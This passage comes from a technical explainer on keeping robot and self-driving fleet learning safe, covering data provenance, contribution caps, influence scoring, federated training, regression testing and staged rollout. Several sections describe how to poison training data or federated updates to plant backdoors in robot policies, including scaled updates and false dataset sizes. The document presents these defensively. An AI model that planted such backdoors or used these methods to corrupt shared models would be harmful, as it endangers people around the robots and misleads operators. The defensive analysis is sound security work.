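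Device attestation extends the check to the robot's software. As the robot starts up, the chip stores a fingerprint of each program that loads, then signs the list of fingerprints. The server can refuse data from a robot whose list doesn't match an approved release. But an intruder who takes over an approved program after it has started may still get valid signatures.

Neither method shows that a recording is a good example to learn from. A robot with a loose camera will produce valid signatures for its misaligned images, and a robot whose operator drops stickered parcels on purpose will produce valid signatures for its recordings of the drops.

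Data lineage records add the site, the operator, the model version that was running, the software that produced the label, and the later models that trained on the recording. If a camera turns out to have been loose since March, engineers can find every affected episode and leave it out of the next round of training. They also need these records to deal with a model they have already released. Tesla's promise not to link clips to cars makes such tracing harder. A random code for each car would let Tesla group one car's clips without storing the owner's name, but grouping the clips also makes it easier to identify the owner.

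Bühler and Schutera want open collections such as LeRobot's to treat provenance as a "first-class concern". LeRobot's collection combined 481 datasets averaging about 48 episodes each, so the 230 poisoned episodes they considered would fill about five ordinary datasets. A signature could tie each dataset to an account, but one person can open five accounts and upload a poisoned dataset from each.

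### A cap on each source

A company that can tell its data sources apart can limit how much each one contributes to training. In the earlier example, one robot out of 96 supplied 16% of every batch because it was the only one doing the fifth task, and a fault put all its targets 20 mm too far to the left. If engineers cap each robot's share at 2% and the model can't distinguish the five tasks, the error across the fleet falls from 3.2 mm to 0.02 × 20 = 0.4 mm.

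If the model can tell them apart, the result depends on what replaces the robot's data. If old demonstrations of the fifth task fill the other 18% of the batch, only a tenth of that task's examples are faulty, and the error falls from 16 mm to 2 mm. Without old demonstrations, the faulty robot is still the only source for the task, and the error still approaches 20 mm, but more slowly.

With the cap, the fleet also takes longer to learn the fifth task when the robot is healthy, because the learner draws an eighth as many live examples of it.

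Capping each robot's share is not enough, because a site with 12 robots could still supply 24% of a batch. Each site also needs a cap, as does each remote operator, because one person may correct robots at many sites. But strict site caps can skew the data, since a warehouse that does most of the fleet's work should usually supply much of the fleet's data. For the two warehouses with identical trays, a 50% cap on each site would produce the equal weighting that left every parcel out of the scanner's range.

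Caps help against broad damage but do little against backdoors. Bühler and Schutera's three poisoned episodes, for example, would have stayed well below a 2% cap.

Failure reports also need a per-robot cap if they determine what the fleet practises. In the earlier example, 95 honest robots reported two failures each and a dishonest one reported 100, about a third of the total. If the learner caps each robot at three times the median number of reports, it counts only six from the dishonest robot, or 3% of the new total.

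### Checking recordings against other evidence

The most basic check is whether a recording is physically possible. Software can compare the commands sent to a robot's arm with the arm's measured positions, and the arm's movement with the change in the camera images.

Such a check would probably have caught Bühler and Schutera's poisoned episodes. They repeated the first observation from a clean recording for the full 15 seconds, while the recorded action told the arm to go to a fixed position. A real arm would have moved, and the view from its wrist camera would have changed. Guo and colleagues also synthesised their poisoned samples, by changing the starting position and the actions. Their attack worked best when the new actions were the opposite of the correct ones. If the video still shows the original movement, the mismatch should be easy to detect.

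Checking that a robot's sensor readings agree with each other does not catch an attacker who steers a real arm through the bad behaviour, such as dropping a parcel. The readings all agree because the robot really did drop the parcel.

Outcome labels need a check that doesn't depend on whoever supplied the label, such as a scale or a barcode scanner at the destination. A second check helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose each of two checks wrongly passes 5% of failed attempts. If their mistakes are independent, 0.25% of failures pass both, but as many as 5% do if both checks use the same camera and have the same blind spot.

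Comparing robots can expose faults that a robot's own sensors don't reveal. An operator could have every arm touch the same reference mark at the start of a shift, which would reveal the 20 mm fault immediately. Having a second robot do the fifth task for an hour would also reveal it, and would give the learner some correct recordings of the task. There are fewer chances to compare cars, but two cars that pass the same junction should record the same kerbs and signs.

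People can also review a random sample, but they will probably miss a small attack. If reviewers watch 1% of the pool, they have a 63% chance of seeing at least one of 100 poisoned recordings, but only a 3% chance of seeing at least one of three. They also have to recognise a poisoned recording when they see it, and a slightly unusual starting position is harder to find than a nonsense word in an instruction, which is easy to search for. According to Bühler and Schutera, it is an open question how few poisoned episodes an auditor can detect and how that number changes as datasets grow.

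### Scoring demonstrations by their effect on the robot

A recorded demonstration can pass all these checks and still make the policy worse. Retraining the policy with and without the demonstration would measure its effect directly, but doing this for thousands of demonstrations would take far too much computation. An influence score instead estimates how the robot's success rate would change if training gave a particular demonstration slightly more weight.

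Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, avoid the retraining by using the finished policy. They let it make a number of attempts and give each success a value of 1 and each failure a value of −1. For every action the robot took in those attempts, they estimate how one step of a demonstration affected it:

influence = −aᵀH⁻¹d

Here d is the gradient of the training loss on the demonstrated step, the direction in which that loss rises fastest. H is a matrix that describes how the training loss curves around the current model weights. −H⁻¹d predicts how the weights would shift if the step counted for more. Multiplying that shift by the gradient a gives the predicted change in the log-probability of the robot's action.

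The demonstration's score is the average, over all attempts, of its influence multiplied by the outcome, which is +1 for a success and −1 for a failure. For example, a hypothetical demonstration has total influences of 0.2 and 0.1 on two successes, and of −0.1 and 0.3 on two failures. Its score is (0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1 − 0.3)/4 = 0.025, which is slightly positive because its total influence is a little higher on the successes than on the failures.

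When a real robot arm had to pull a book from a shelf, choosing demonstrations by this score raised its success rate from 44% to 84%. The original policy had learned to pull the book out horizontally whenever the background was white, even with another book on top. The scores identified the demonstrations responsible, using only 25 attempts and their outcomes. On a knot-tying task, the method improved success by 38%. These success rates also come from 25 attempts each, so they are rough, but the gain on the bookshelf task is too large to attribute to chance.

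Removing data doesn't always help. In one simulated task, Agia and colleagues found that discarding almost any demonstration made the policy worse, while in another, about 15% of the data was enough.

*DataMIL* (Dass, Khaddaj and colleagues, 2025) selects training data using a "datamodel", which predicts how well a policy would do if it trained on a given subset of the data. In the simplest version, the researchers train many policies on random subsets, then find a score for each recording so that the scores in a subset add up to the performance of the policy trained on it. Another version needs less computation because it calculates the scores from gradients. To avoid running a robot each time, they measure performance by how closely a policy matches a few held-out demonstrations. Across 50 simulated tasks, the selected data gave a 10% improvement over the best earlier methods. The highest-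 and lowest-scoring recordings often looked alike, which suggests that a person watching them might not spot the harmful ones.

Chen, Lessing and colleagues (2025), in *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience*, describe a method called Demo-SCORE. They train a policy on all the demonstrations, let it make some attempts, and train a small classifier to tell its successes from its failures. They then discard demonstrations that resemble the failures. Success rates rose by 15 to 35 percentage points, and fewer than 100 attempts can be enough to train the classifier. But the classifier's input is the position of the robot's joints, so it can't detect a sticker on a parcel.

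Newer work has made influence scores practical for larger models. *ATHENA* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cut the computing time for a VLA with billions of weights from 8,055 processor-hours to 26. It also found that a single ranking for all tasks tends to favour the tasks with the strongest gradients, so it combines a demonstration's rank within its own task with its rank for the others. On six real tasks, the policy succeeded in 68% of attempts when trained on its chosen two-thirds of the data, against 60% with all of it. That is 12 more successes in 150 attempts, which could be luck. A random two-thirds gave 50%, which is much more convincing evidence that the selection helped.

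High scores can also go to many near-copies of one good demonstration. *TUCO* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) therefore looks at which of the robot's attempts each demonstration affects, and prefers demonstrations that add something to those already chosen. When the method selected simulated demonstrations for training alongside real ones, success on three real tasks was 35 to 80 percentage points higher than with all the simulated data. It also beat random selections of the same size, so using less simulated data doesn't explain the whole gain.

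Scoring data is too slow for the fleets that update their models fastest. Agia and colleagues say their method takes about as much computing as training the policy, and *DataMIL* takes several times more, whereas *SOP* sends out new weights within seconds. A company could still score its pool of data overnight.

These experiments used demonstrations of uneven quality, not deliberate poisoning. Influence scores probably have a serious weakness against backdoors because they depend on which attempts the robot happens to make. If no parcel in those attempts has the sticker, the poisoned demonstrations may look harmless or even useful. But once someone has seen robots drop stickered parcels, the same calculation could help find the recordings that taught them to do it.

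### Defences tested on poisoned VLAs

Guo and colleagues tested three defences against their own attack, in which an unusual starting position makes the arm fail. They adapted all three from defences for other kinds of model, because they found none designed for VLAs.

| Defence | What it does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-pruning | Removes up to 10% of the network's neurons | The attack still worked more than 90% of the time, and ordinary performance fell |
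| Image compression | Reduces image quality to remove visual cues | At 50% quality the attack worked 86% of the time, and ordinary performance fell sharply |
| Semantic Shield | Directs the model's attention to meaningful parts of the image during training | The average success of the attack went from 90.0% to 89.7% |

The last two results are weak evidence about defences in general, because the cue was not in the image. Compression might work better against a sticker, but a company that prepares only for visual cues would miss this attack. Bühler and Schutera cite other work where cleaning up the written instructions, or adding random variation to the model's input, also failed to stop attacks on VLAs.

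The results from Guo and colleagues suggest that a company shouldn't count on removing a backdoor after training. None of the three defences they tried examines where the data came from, limits any contributor's share, or checks whether the recorded actions are possible, so the results don't show that such measures would fail.

### Training without collecting the recordings

Customers may refuse to send recordings at all. *FedVLA* (2025) points out that robot data from people's homes often exposes private information, and a warehouse's video can reveal what it sells and how fast. Federated learning lets such sites contribute without uploading their recordings. The server sends out the shared model, each site trains a copy on its own data, and the site returns only the changes to the model weights. The server then combines them:

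new model = old model + w₁Δ₁ + w₂Δ₂ + … + wₙΔₙ

Δ₁ is the change from site 1, and w₁ is usually that site's share of the total data.

*An Empirical Study and Open Testbed for Federated Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language-Action Models* (Duan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compared federated training with central pooling on 40 simulated tasks, split among eight sites. For the model π0.5, federated training did as well as pooling (97.5% success against 97.0%). It did worse for GR00T N1.7 (91.0% against 96.75%) and much worse for the small SmolVLA (75.25% against 90.0%). The federated figures are the best scores from each run, so they slightly overstate its performance. On real arms at two and three sites, pooling did better, which the paper attributes to differences in calibration between the sites. *Co-VLA* (Li, Er and colleagues, 2026) reports that a different way of combining the sites' models gave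 results comparable to pooling.

Sharing updates does not fully protect privacy. *ForgeVLA* (2026) cites earlier research in which unprotected updates revealed some of the training data. One remedy is secure aggregation, which hides each site's update from the server. In a simple version with two sites, one site adds a large random number to its update and the other subtracts the same number. Each value is meaningless to the server by itself, but the random numbers cancel when the server adds the two values, so the sum is correct.

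Federated learning also hides poisoned data. If a site's staff record 100 bad episodes, the company can't watch them or compare them with a barcode scan. It receives only millions of small changes to the model weights, and nobody can detect a sticker by inspecting those. With secure aggregation, the company also can't tell which site an unusual change came from.

A site may even lie about the size of its dataset. In Duan and colleagues' system, each site reports how many samples it trained on. If nine sites each truthfully report 1,000 samples and a tenth falsely claims 100,000, a server that weights by those figures gives the tenth site 92% of the influence.

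Eugene Bagdasaryan and colleagues demonstrated a more direct attack in 2018. Suppose ten sites have equal weight and the shared model has nearly stopped changing. An attacker trains a copy with a backdoor and multiplies its update by ten before sending it. The server then averages the updates, dividing the attacker's by ten, so the shared model becomes almost exactly the attacker's copy. In their experiments, one round was enough to plant a backdoor that worked every time. One backdoor made an image classifier label cars with a certain feature, such as green paint, as birds.

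*On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) explains that a backdoor can also remain after the attacker stops participating. *Targeted Attacks and Defenses for Distributed Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks* (2025) describes a test on vehicle networks in which attackers changed training labels so that a jointly trained detector would miss incoming attacks. The damage grew with the number of vehicles they controlled. The attack was hard to notice because the detector still handled harmless traffic well.

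*Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) argues that research often exaggerates the danger from attackers. In many studies, the attacker takes part in every training round. But if a server picks 10 of 100 devices at random each round, an attacker would have to control 71 of the 100 to have at least four among those picked in 99% of rounds. In more realistic tests, several attacks became unreliable or visibly damaged the model. These results are reassuring for a fleet with millions of cars, but less so for ten warehouses that all take part in every round.

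A company choosing between these arrangements gives up some ability to inspect the data for each gain in privacy:

| | Central pooling | Federated learning | Federated learning with secure aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company receives | The recordings | Each site's update | Only the combined update |
| What its staff can inspect | The scene, the actions and the outcome | Whether one site's update is unusual | Whether the combined model behaves badly |
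| Main privacy risk | Theft or misuse of the recordings | Reconstruction of training data from an update | What the shared model itself reveals |

The customer could run the physics and outcome checks on its own computers and use attestation to show that it had started the approved checking software. But the company would still have to trust the customer's account of what was in front of the robots.

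### Averages that resist one bad site

If the server can compare updates, it can use robust aggregation, which replaces the ordinary average with one that limits how much a single site can change the result. Suppose nine sites send a change close to 1 for some model weight, and the tenth sends 100. The mean is about (9 × 1 + 100)/10 = 10.9, roughly ten times what it would be without the tenth site. The median, the middle of the sorted changes, stays at about 1.

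A trimmed mean discards the highest and lowest values and averages the rest, which also gives about 1. The server repeats either calculation for every weight in the model.

Krum, which Peva Blanchard and colleagues introduced in 2017, compares whole updates instead. If one of ten sites may be bad, Krum adds up the squared distances from each update to its seven nearest neighbours. It then uses the update with the smallest total and ignores the other nine. An update of 100 is far from all the others, so Krum won't use it.

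All three methods can fail if an attacker controls enough sites or keeps its updates close to the honest ones. They also work best when honest sites resemble one another. In the experiment by Duan and colleagues, each site had five tasks that no other site had, so even honest sites differed from one another. Krum would have kept one site's update in each round and discarded the rest. Duan and colleagues tested three other ways of combining updates, none of which was designed to resist poisoning.

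Few platforms offer these methods. Chen, Zhao and colleagues list 14 platforms, of which 11 have no stated defence against poisoning. The other three offer Krum, and two of them also offer a related method called Bulyan.

### When the outlier is the only site with snow

Suppose the tenth site is honest and the only one with snow. Some of the model's weights matter mainly for driving on snow. For one of these weights, the other nine sites send a change of about 0 and the tenth sends a change of 1. The mean is about 0.1, so the shared model learns a little about snow in each round, whereas the median is about 0, so a model updated with the median learns almost nothing about snow, however much snow data the tenth site collects.

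A rule that looks only at how unusual an update is will treat a site that has recorded a real new situation the same as a site that is planting a backdoor with a sticker, because in both cases the other sites have recorded nothing like it. This is a problem because a fleet learning loop exists largely to find situations that most of its robots have never met.

Limiting the size of each update is a better compromise than taking the median. With a limit of 2, the tenth site's update of 100 is cut to 2, and the mean is 1.1. The change of 1 for snow is within the limit, so it still counts in full. An attacker can still shift the model gradually by staying within the limit, but can no longer take it over in one round.

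Telling the snow from the sticker requires evidence from outside the update. With central pooling, a person can watch the clip, check the weather on that date, and hold the recordings back until a second car has driven the same road. A federated server can't do this without the site's help. It could leave the unusual part of the model at the site that needs it, but then the other sites learn nothing about snow. Duan and colleagues found that keeping part of a policy local can help when the original model is weak, but in their experiments it left no usable shared model.

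Holding back unusual recordings for a person to review is practical only for small fleets. The 96-robot fleet recorded 9,834 episodes in a day. If software flagged 1% of them, reviewing each for two minutes would take a little over three hours. Amazon's Robin arms handled 5 million packages a day, and reviewing 1% of those for ten seconds each would take about 139 hours.

*CUPID* comes closest to testing this problem on a real robot. The arm had to tuck a recycling bin under a shelf. In two-thirds of the demonstrations it slid the bin into place, and in the rest it picked the bin up first. The researchers then shifted the weight inside the bin, which made sliding unreliable, and the original policy failed every time. Two methods that considered demonstration quality gave the rarer pick-up demonstrations lower scores because their movements varied more, so the retrained policies kept sliding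 the bin. Influence scores based only on outcomes favoured the pick-up demonstrations, and success rose to between 84% and 88%.

This was possible because the robot had already failed with the altered bin. If the 25 attempts had used the ordinary bin, sliding would probably have worked, and the scores would have been unlikely to favour the method the fleet was about to need. For the same reason, a company that wants its scoring to keep the snow recordings has to include snow in the attempts used for scoring, even if only one of its sites ever gets snow.

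## Testing a retrained model against the old one

Retraining a model on one job can change how it does others, whereas rewriting the code that reads barcodes leaves the code that opens the gripper as it was. A batch of crisp-bag recordings can change every unfrozen weight, including many that the robot uses to pick up cartons. Engineers therefore have to test the new model on jobs unrelated to the new data.

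A higher average score isn't enough, because the retrained model can still get cases wrong that the old model got right. Researchers call these cases *negative flips*. A positive flip is the reverse. The negative flip rate is the number of negative flips divided by the number of test cases.

Suppose engineers run both versions on 10,000 recorded picks for which they know the right answer:

| | New model right | New model wrong |
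|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 8,900 | 300 |
| Old model wrong | 500 | 300 |

Suppose the old model is right on 9,200 of 10,000 picks and the new one on 9,400, so accuracy rises from 92% to 94%. The new model corrects 500 of the old model's errors, but it also makes 300 negative flips, picks the old model got right and the new one gets wrong, a rate of 3%. If those 300 are scattered over forty sites, probably nobody will notice. But if they all come from one site that supplied 500 of the picks, and the old model was right on 450 of those, accuracy there falls from 90% to 40% at best.

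### Why better models still flip

Much of the early work on negative flips concerned image classifiers. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) describes two copies of a network that were trained on the same images and differed only in their random starting weights. Both were 78.3% accurate, but they differed on 10.4% of the test images. If half of those differences went each way, replacing one copy with the other would cause negative flips on 5.2% of the test images with no gain in accuracy. Even replacing an early network with a far more accurate one caused negative flips on 3% of them.

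*ELODI* (2022) notes that negative flips include mistakes the new model makes with high confidence, so sending only low-confidence cases to a person would miss some of them. *Targeting Negative Flips in Active Learning using Validation Sets* (2024) measures negative flips when the new model has trained on more data than the old one, which is the usual situation in a fleet. An update can also make a model more fragile on cases it still gets right, as *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) points out.

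Flips are harder to count with robots because chance affects every attempt. Suppose a model attempts each of many tasks twice, with an 80% chance of success each time. It will succeed the first time and fail the second in 0.8 × 0.2 = 16% of cases. Comparing the model with itself therefore gives a negative flip rate of 16%. Engineers need to measure this baseline before they attribute flips to an update.

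*LIBERO-MAX* (2026) sorts robot attempts into the same four groups, but it compares attempts with and without a sudden change in the scene, not two versions of a model. It tests 14 policies in simulation, with 8,000 pairs of attempts each. The success rate of the small model SmolVLA fell by 11 points, the smallest drop of any policy. But SmolVLA succeeded in just 26.1% of attempts without the change, and the change turned 56.1% of those successes into failures, the largest share of any policy.

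### Keeping what the old model could do

Yan and colleagues also changed the training to prevent flips. They added a term to the loss that penalises the new model for moving away from the old one:

total loss = usual loss + sum of (α + β × R) × D

For each training example, D is the distance between the two models' outputs, and R is 1 if the old model was right and 0 if it was wrong, so the penalty for differing from the old model is greatest on examples it got right. Retraining a network of the same design with this penalty cut the negative flip rate from 6.44% to 2.35%, while the error rate rose from 30.29% to 30.47%. Averaging the outputs of several networks cut the negative flip rate further, to 1.70%, but needed about 16 times as many weights.

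In a fleet, R would depend on the success labels. If a sensor can't detect that a charger is missing from a closed phone box, the penalty would preserve the old model's tendency to leave the charger out.

Karli and Fitzgerald (2026), in *RECALL*, measured what retraining does to a VLA on ten simulated tasks. They recorded new demonstrations for the five tasks it did worst, starting from moments when software predicted that the robot needed help. Then they retrained it with different amounts of old data:

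| Training data | Success on the five weak tasks | Success on the other five | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 32.0% | 87.6% | 59.8% |
| New recordings only | 0.4% | 56.4% | 28.4% |
| New recordings, plus old ones of the weak tasks | 42.8% | 83.6% | 63.2% |
| New recordings, plus all the old ones | 49.2% | 95.6% | 72.4% |

The third row shows a 4-point drop in success on tasks that already worked, which the 3.4-point rise in overall success would hide. Chance could produce either change in this many attempts. But the drop was probably real, because the model did significantly worse on those tasks than another version that also trained on their old recordings (83.6% against 90.0%).

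Karli and Fitzgerald also tried penalizing changes to the weights that mattered most to the old skills. This kept the retrained model close to the old one, which prevented forgetting but also prevented learning. Success stayed at 90.8% on the other five tasks and at 32.0% on the weak tasks.

Other studies, such as *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026), find less forgetting. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) reports little forgetting when VLAs learn one task after another by reinforcement learning. That result depended on a combination of factors, including a large pretrained model, and severe forgetting returned when the researchers removed any one of them. An operator has reason to hope that a large model will keep its old skills, but still has to check.

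### What each kind of test catches

| Test | Good at catching | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Bank of past failures | The return of a known fault | Faults that nobody has recorded |
| Replay of logged data | Changed decisions on exactly the same input | What would have followed from the new decision |
| Simulation | Errors that build up over a whole task | Anything the simulator gets wrong, such as how a soft bag slips |
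| Shadow mode | Disagreements in situations that the testers didn't think of | How the model would behave in control |
| Fixed routes and test workcells | Failures of the complete machine under repeatable conditions | Places and goods outside the course |
| Robots kept out of training | Reliance on the quirks of the training robots | Differences between sites, if the test robots share a room |

Software engineers call a bank of past failures a regression suite. *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (2026), a paper on software agents, recommends adding every failed case to the suite after each round of testing. A robot fleet could do the same, but recordings of its failures are also the ones the model can learn most from. If the same recordings are used for both training and testing, a good score may show only that the model has memorised them. Operators can avoid this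 by keeping some failures out of training, along with other recordings from the same place and day.

Replay is the easiest way to compare two versions, because both receive identical input. But the log contains the outcome of only one action. When Amazon's old model gripped a mailer in the middle and the new one would grip it near the edge, the log can't show whether the edge grip would have held. Replay can still find where the versions disagree. If they choose the same pick for 980,000 of a million packages, any real change in performance has to come from the other 20,000, and engineers can focus their simulator runs and physical trials on those.

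A simulator can run both versions from the same scene, with each version's mistakes affecting the situations it faces next. The test is only as accurate as the simulator's model of the world. Tesla's simulator and driving network share training data, so both may be weak in the same situations.

### Tesla's tests in Europe

Tesla's European filing gives detailed results for fixed routes. Between June and November 2025, its trained safety drivers took cars along one route in each of six cities (Amsterdam, Barcelona, Copenhagen, Munich, Paris and Rome), making 611 drives in total. Each junction, crossing, roundabout or sign on a route counted as a scenario test, which the car passed if the driver didn't have to take over. Tesla says it had not trained the system on these routes. If that also means the training data included no owners' clips from those streets, memorised streets can't explain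 the results.

The results add up to about 233,000 tests and 2,270 failures, a pass rate of 99.0%. Each drive averaged nearly four failures, though a single takeover at a complicated junction may have counted as a failure in several tests. Tesla reports no safety-critical events, but the drivers were there to prevent them, so this result describes the car and driver together.

A drive contained about 380 tests on average, and the next drive on the same route repeated most of them, so the number of tests overstates the amount of independent evidence. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026) similarly argues that statisticians should count a factory robot's runs rather than its jobs, because jobs within a run depend on what earlier jobs left behind. Tesla's confidence intervals are probably too narrow because they were calculated as if every test were independent.

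The average also hides some large differences. Cars passed 94.1% of motorway exits overall. Tesla divides its daytime results into six unlabelled blocks, apparently one per city. The cars failed 26 of 113 exits in one block and none of the 507 in the other five. The block with the failures has as many exits as motorway entries, so all 26 may have happened at a single exit that the car reached once per drive. Bus lane results were also lower in one block, with 80% passed, compared with 98% to 100% in the three others that had bus lanes.

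Tesla's engineering fleet also drove the system on ordinary European roads without a collision. The filing gives the distance as over 793,000 miles in some places and 993,940 in another, perhaps because Tesla updated only one of the figures. By Tesla's count, people in Europe who drive its cars manually with active safety features have about 0.28 major collisions per million miles. At that rate, drivers would cover 793,000 miles without a major collision about 80% of the time. The test cars would need to drive more than 10 million miles without a major collision to show that the system was better than those drivers.

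All of this evidence comes from Tesla, which chose the routes and trained the drivers. It also doesn't compare one software version with the next. The route results pool six months of driving, and if Tesla changed the software in that time, an improvement in one version could hide a regression in another.

Tesla's North American figures come a little closer to comparing old and new models, because they compare periods. In the first ten months of 2025, the system had 0.38 major collisions per million miles on busier town streets, down from 0.67 in the same months of 2024. On highways the rate went from 0.10 to 0.12, but the data are consistent with anything from a fall of about 20% to a rise of 75%. On minor local roads the rate improved over the year as a whole, but rose from 0.24 in the first quarter of 2025 to 1.16 in October. That rise is based on 19 collisions and is one of many possible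 comparisons, so it may be chance. Each period may also include several versions of the software.

### What a good score can prove

The best phone-packing policy in *Learning from Fleet Experience* succeeded in 118 of 120 trials, 59 out of 60 on each of two robots that had supplied no training data. The 95% interval for that 98.3% success rate is about 94% to 99.5%, so the true failure rate could reasonably be anything from 1 in 200 to 1 in 17. At the 96-robot fleet's pace of 9,834 episodes a day, that would mean between about 50 and 580 failures a day.

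Even a test with no failures can't show that a robot never fails. If a robot fails each trial with probability p, its chance of completing n independent trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an upper bound on p of roughly 3/n, so after 3,000 trials with no failures, a tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000. Amazon's Robin arms handle 5 million packages a day, so a rate just under that bound would still mean almost 5,000 failures a day.

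For a rare and serious event, such as an arm hitting a person, an operator might want a rate below one in a million trials. Showing that directly would take 3 million trials without an incident, and retraining partly restarts the count because those trials tested the old weights. A loop that releases new weights every few minutes can't collect even 3,000 trials of one version. Its operators have to rely on protection that retraining doesn't change, such as fixed limits on speed and force.

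Comparing two versions of a model takes more trials than people tend to expect. *Physical AI* (2026) calculates that an 80% chance of detecting the difference between success rates of 60% and 70% requires about 356 independent trials of each policy. By the same method, detecting a drop from 95% to 90% requires about 430 trials of each. Robotics experiments often use far fewer, and *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) repeats a warning that many papers in the field may be measuring statistical noise.

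When both versions face the same cases, *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* recommends McNemar's test, which uses only the flips. The test statistic is (P − N)²/(P + N), where P and N are the numbers of positive and negative flips, and a result above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level. Fifty positive flips and 30 negative ones give 400/80 = 5, so the new model is probably better on average. Somebody still needs to check the 30 cases where the old model succeeded and the new one failed.

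Testers can also save trials by stopping early if they use a sequential test, which allows for repeated checking. If they check an ordinary test after every attempt and stop at the first significant result, they will declare false improvements far more than 5% of the time. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) reports that its sequential test needed up to 70% fewer trials than standard methods, and that it distinguished between policies faster when testers scored partial progress instead of only success or failure.

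Choosing the best of many candidates also inflates the winner's score. Suppose engineers train 20 versions that all succeed 80% of the time and test each one 100 times. The winner will typically score about 87%. The engineers could detect this inflation by running new tests on the winner alone.

### One robot and one site at a time

*Learning from Fleet Experience* contains a good example of what a pooled score can hide. Its phone-charging policy trained with corrections from four robots succeeded in 71 of 120 trials, and so did the one trained with eight. On the first test robot, successes rose from 39 to 43 out of 60. On the second, they fell from 32 to 28. Changes of four could easily be luck, but a gap as wide as 43 to 28 would arise only about once in 200 times if the policy worked equally well on both robots. (The study reports more than 50 such pairs, so one wide gap is less surprising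 than it sounds.)

In the same study, retraining on eight robots' own experience lowered success at assembling stools from 81.7% to 75.0%. One of the two test robots fell from 50 successes to 41, while the other rose from 48 to 49. But chance alone would produce an overall change this large about one time in five.

The same problem occurs on a larger scale across sites. Suppose an operator runs 30 trials at each of 40 sites, and 95% succeed. If success at one site then drops to 50%, the fleet's average falls by only 1.1 points, which is within the margin of error for 1,200 trials. The drop would be obvious in that site's own results, with about 15 successes in 30 trials instead of the expected 28 or 29. However, the operator should expect some false alarms from testing each site separately, because a test with a 5% false-positive rate will flag an average of two out of 40 healthy sites.

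Small drops in success rate are much harder to find at small sites. *RoboLab* (2026) puts the margin of error at about 30 percentage points either way for ten trials with a success rate near 50%. With 100 trials, it is still about 10 points. A site that uses its robot 20 times a day would need 43 days to run the 860 trials that can distinguish a 95% success rate from a 90% one, and the fleet may have moved on to another version by then. Replaying the site's old recordings through both versions is a sensible substitute, since it needs no new trials and shows where to look for a drop.

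The variety of the trials matters as well as their number. A hundred picks of the same bag show how reliably the model picks that bag, but give very little evidence about the next product the retailer stocks. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* argues that the relevant count for a claim about unfamiliar objects is the number of objects tested.

### Backdoors that the tests never set off

This arithmetic doesn't apply to a backdoor whose cue is missing from the tests. Three thousand trials without a failure can bound the failure rate only for similar conditions. If a certain sticker is on one parcel in 100,000, a random sample of 3,000 parcels has only a 3% chance of including it. Testers who return the arm to the same position before every trial will never trigger a backdoor like the one Guo and colleagues planted, whose cue was an unusual starting position. Ordinary test scores give little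 warning, because a poisoned model can perform almost normally when the cue is absent.

Testers can search for cues by adding stickers, objects and odd words, or by changing how the arm starts. This can find crude backdoors and ones that respond to many similar cues, but there are too many possibilities to try them all. An arm with six joints and ten positions per joint has a million starting positions. At 30 seconds each, one robot would need almost a year to try them all, and that would test only one kind of cue.

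Neural Cleanse, which Bolun Wang and colleagues published in 2019, searches an image classifier more systematically by using its gradients. For each answer the classifier can give, it looks for the smallest patch that produces that answer on almost any image. If one answer needs a much smaller patch than the rest, somebody may have planted that patch as a cue. Robot policies are harder to search because they produce long movements instead of choosing from a short list of answers, and the harm may come well after the cue. The search can also raise false alarms, because a well-chosen patch can fool many clean networks too.

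Testing also has a theoretical limit. Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues showed in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone who controls the training can plant a backdoor that no efficient test of the model's responses will find. A warehouse worker who can only add recordings doesn't have that much control, but a search that finds no backdoor still can't prove that a model is clean.

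Odd inputs can cause errors in clean models too, as Bühler and Schutera's nonsense word did, so it makes sense to test the old and new versions on the same ones. If a sticker doesn't affect the old model but repeatedly makes the new one drop the parcel, engineers can try to trace this negative flip to particular recordings. The comparison won't reveal a backdoor that the old model already had, because both versions would drop the parcel.

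## Staged rollout, monitoring and rollback

A model can pass every test and still have a fault that shows up only on customers' roads or with customers' goods. In a staged rollout, the operator gives the new model to a small part of the fleet and compares those robots with robots still running the old version. The operator widens the release only if the new version does well enough.

An invented plan for a fleet of picking robots might look like this:

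| Stage | Who gets the new model | What stops the release |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Robots in the company's own test hall | Any kind of failure the old model didn't have |
| 2 | One robot at each of ten sites | A clear rise in drops or human takeovers |
| 3 | A random tenth of the fleet | A rise at any one site, even if the average is steady |
| 4 | Every robot, with the old version still stored on it | The same signs, followed by a rollback |

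The operator should set the stopping rules before the release, because people are tempted to explain away a bad number afterwards. Each stage also needs enough attempts to show a change in the success rate. Distinguishing a 95% success rate from a 90% one takes 430 picks, which 1% of Amazon's Robin arms would make in about 12 minutes. But some harm takes longer to appear. A customer who receives a bent book may complain a week later, so a stage that lasts an afternoon would miss the damage.

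### Employees first, then volunteers

Tesla employees were already testing version 14.3 of Full Self-Driving on 1 April 2026, when Musk said a wide release would start by the end of the week. Tesla North's *Tesla FSD 14.3 Launches with 2026.2.9.6 Update* (2026) reported on 7 April that the rollout had begun. According to Tesla Oracle, only the original beta testers, most of them influencers, received it at first. TeslaFi, a site that tracks software on its users' cars, counted four installations in the first day.

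In version 14.3, Tesla changed the driving network and also rewrote the compiler and runtime, the software that prepares the network for the car's chip and runs it there. If the first cars to get the update had braked late, engineers would have had to work out whether the weights or the runtime caused it. Releasing the two changes separately would have made a fault easier to trace but would have taken longer.

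Tesla used a similar order for v14 Lite, a smaller version for older cars. Elluswamy said that early-access customers would get it first and that the release would expand "over the next few weeks", depending on feedback (Asianet Newsable, *TSLA Stock Rises Premarket*).

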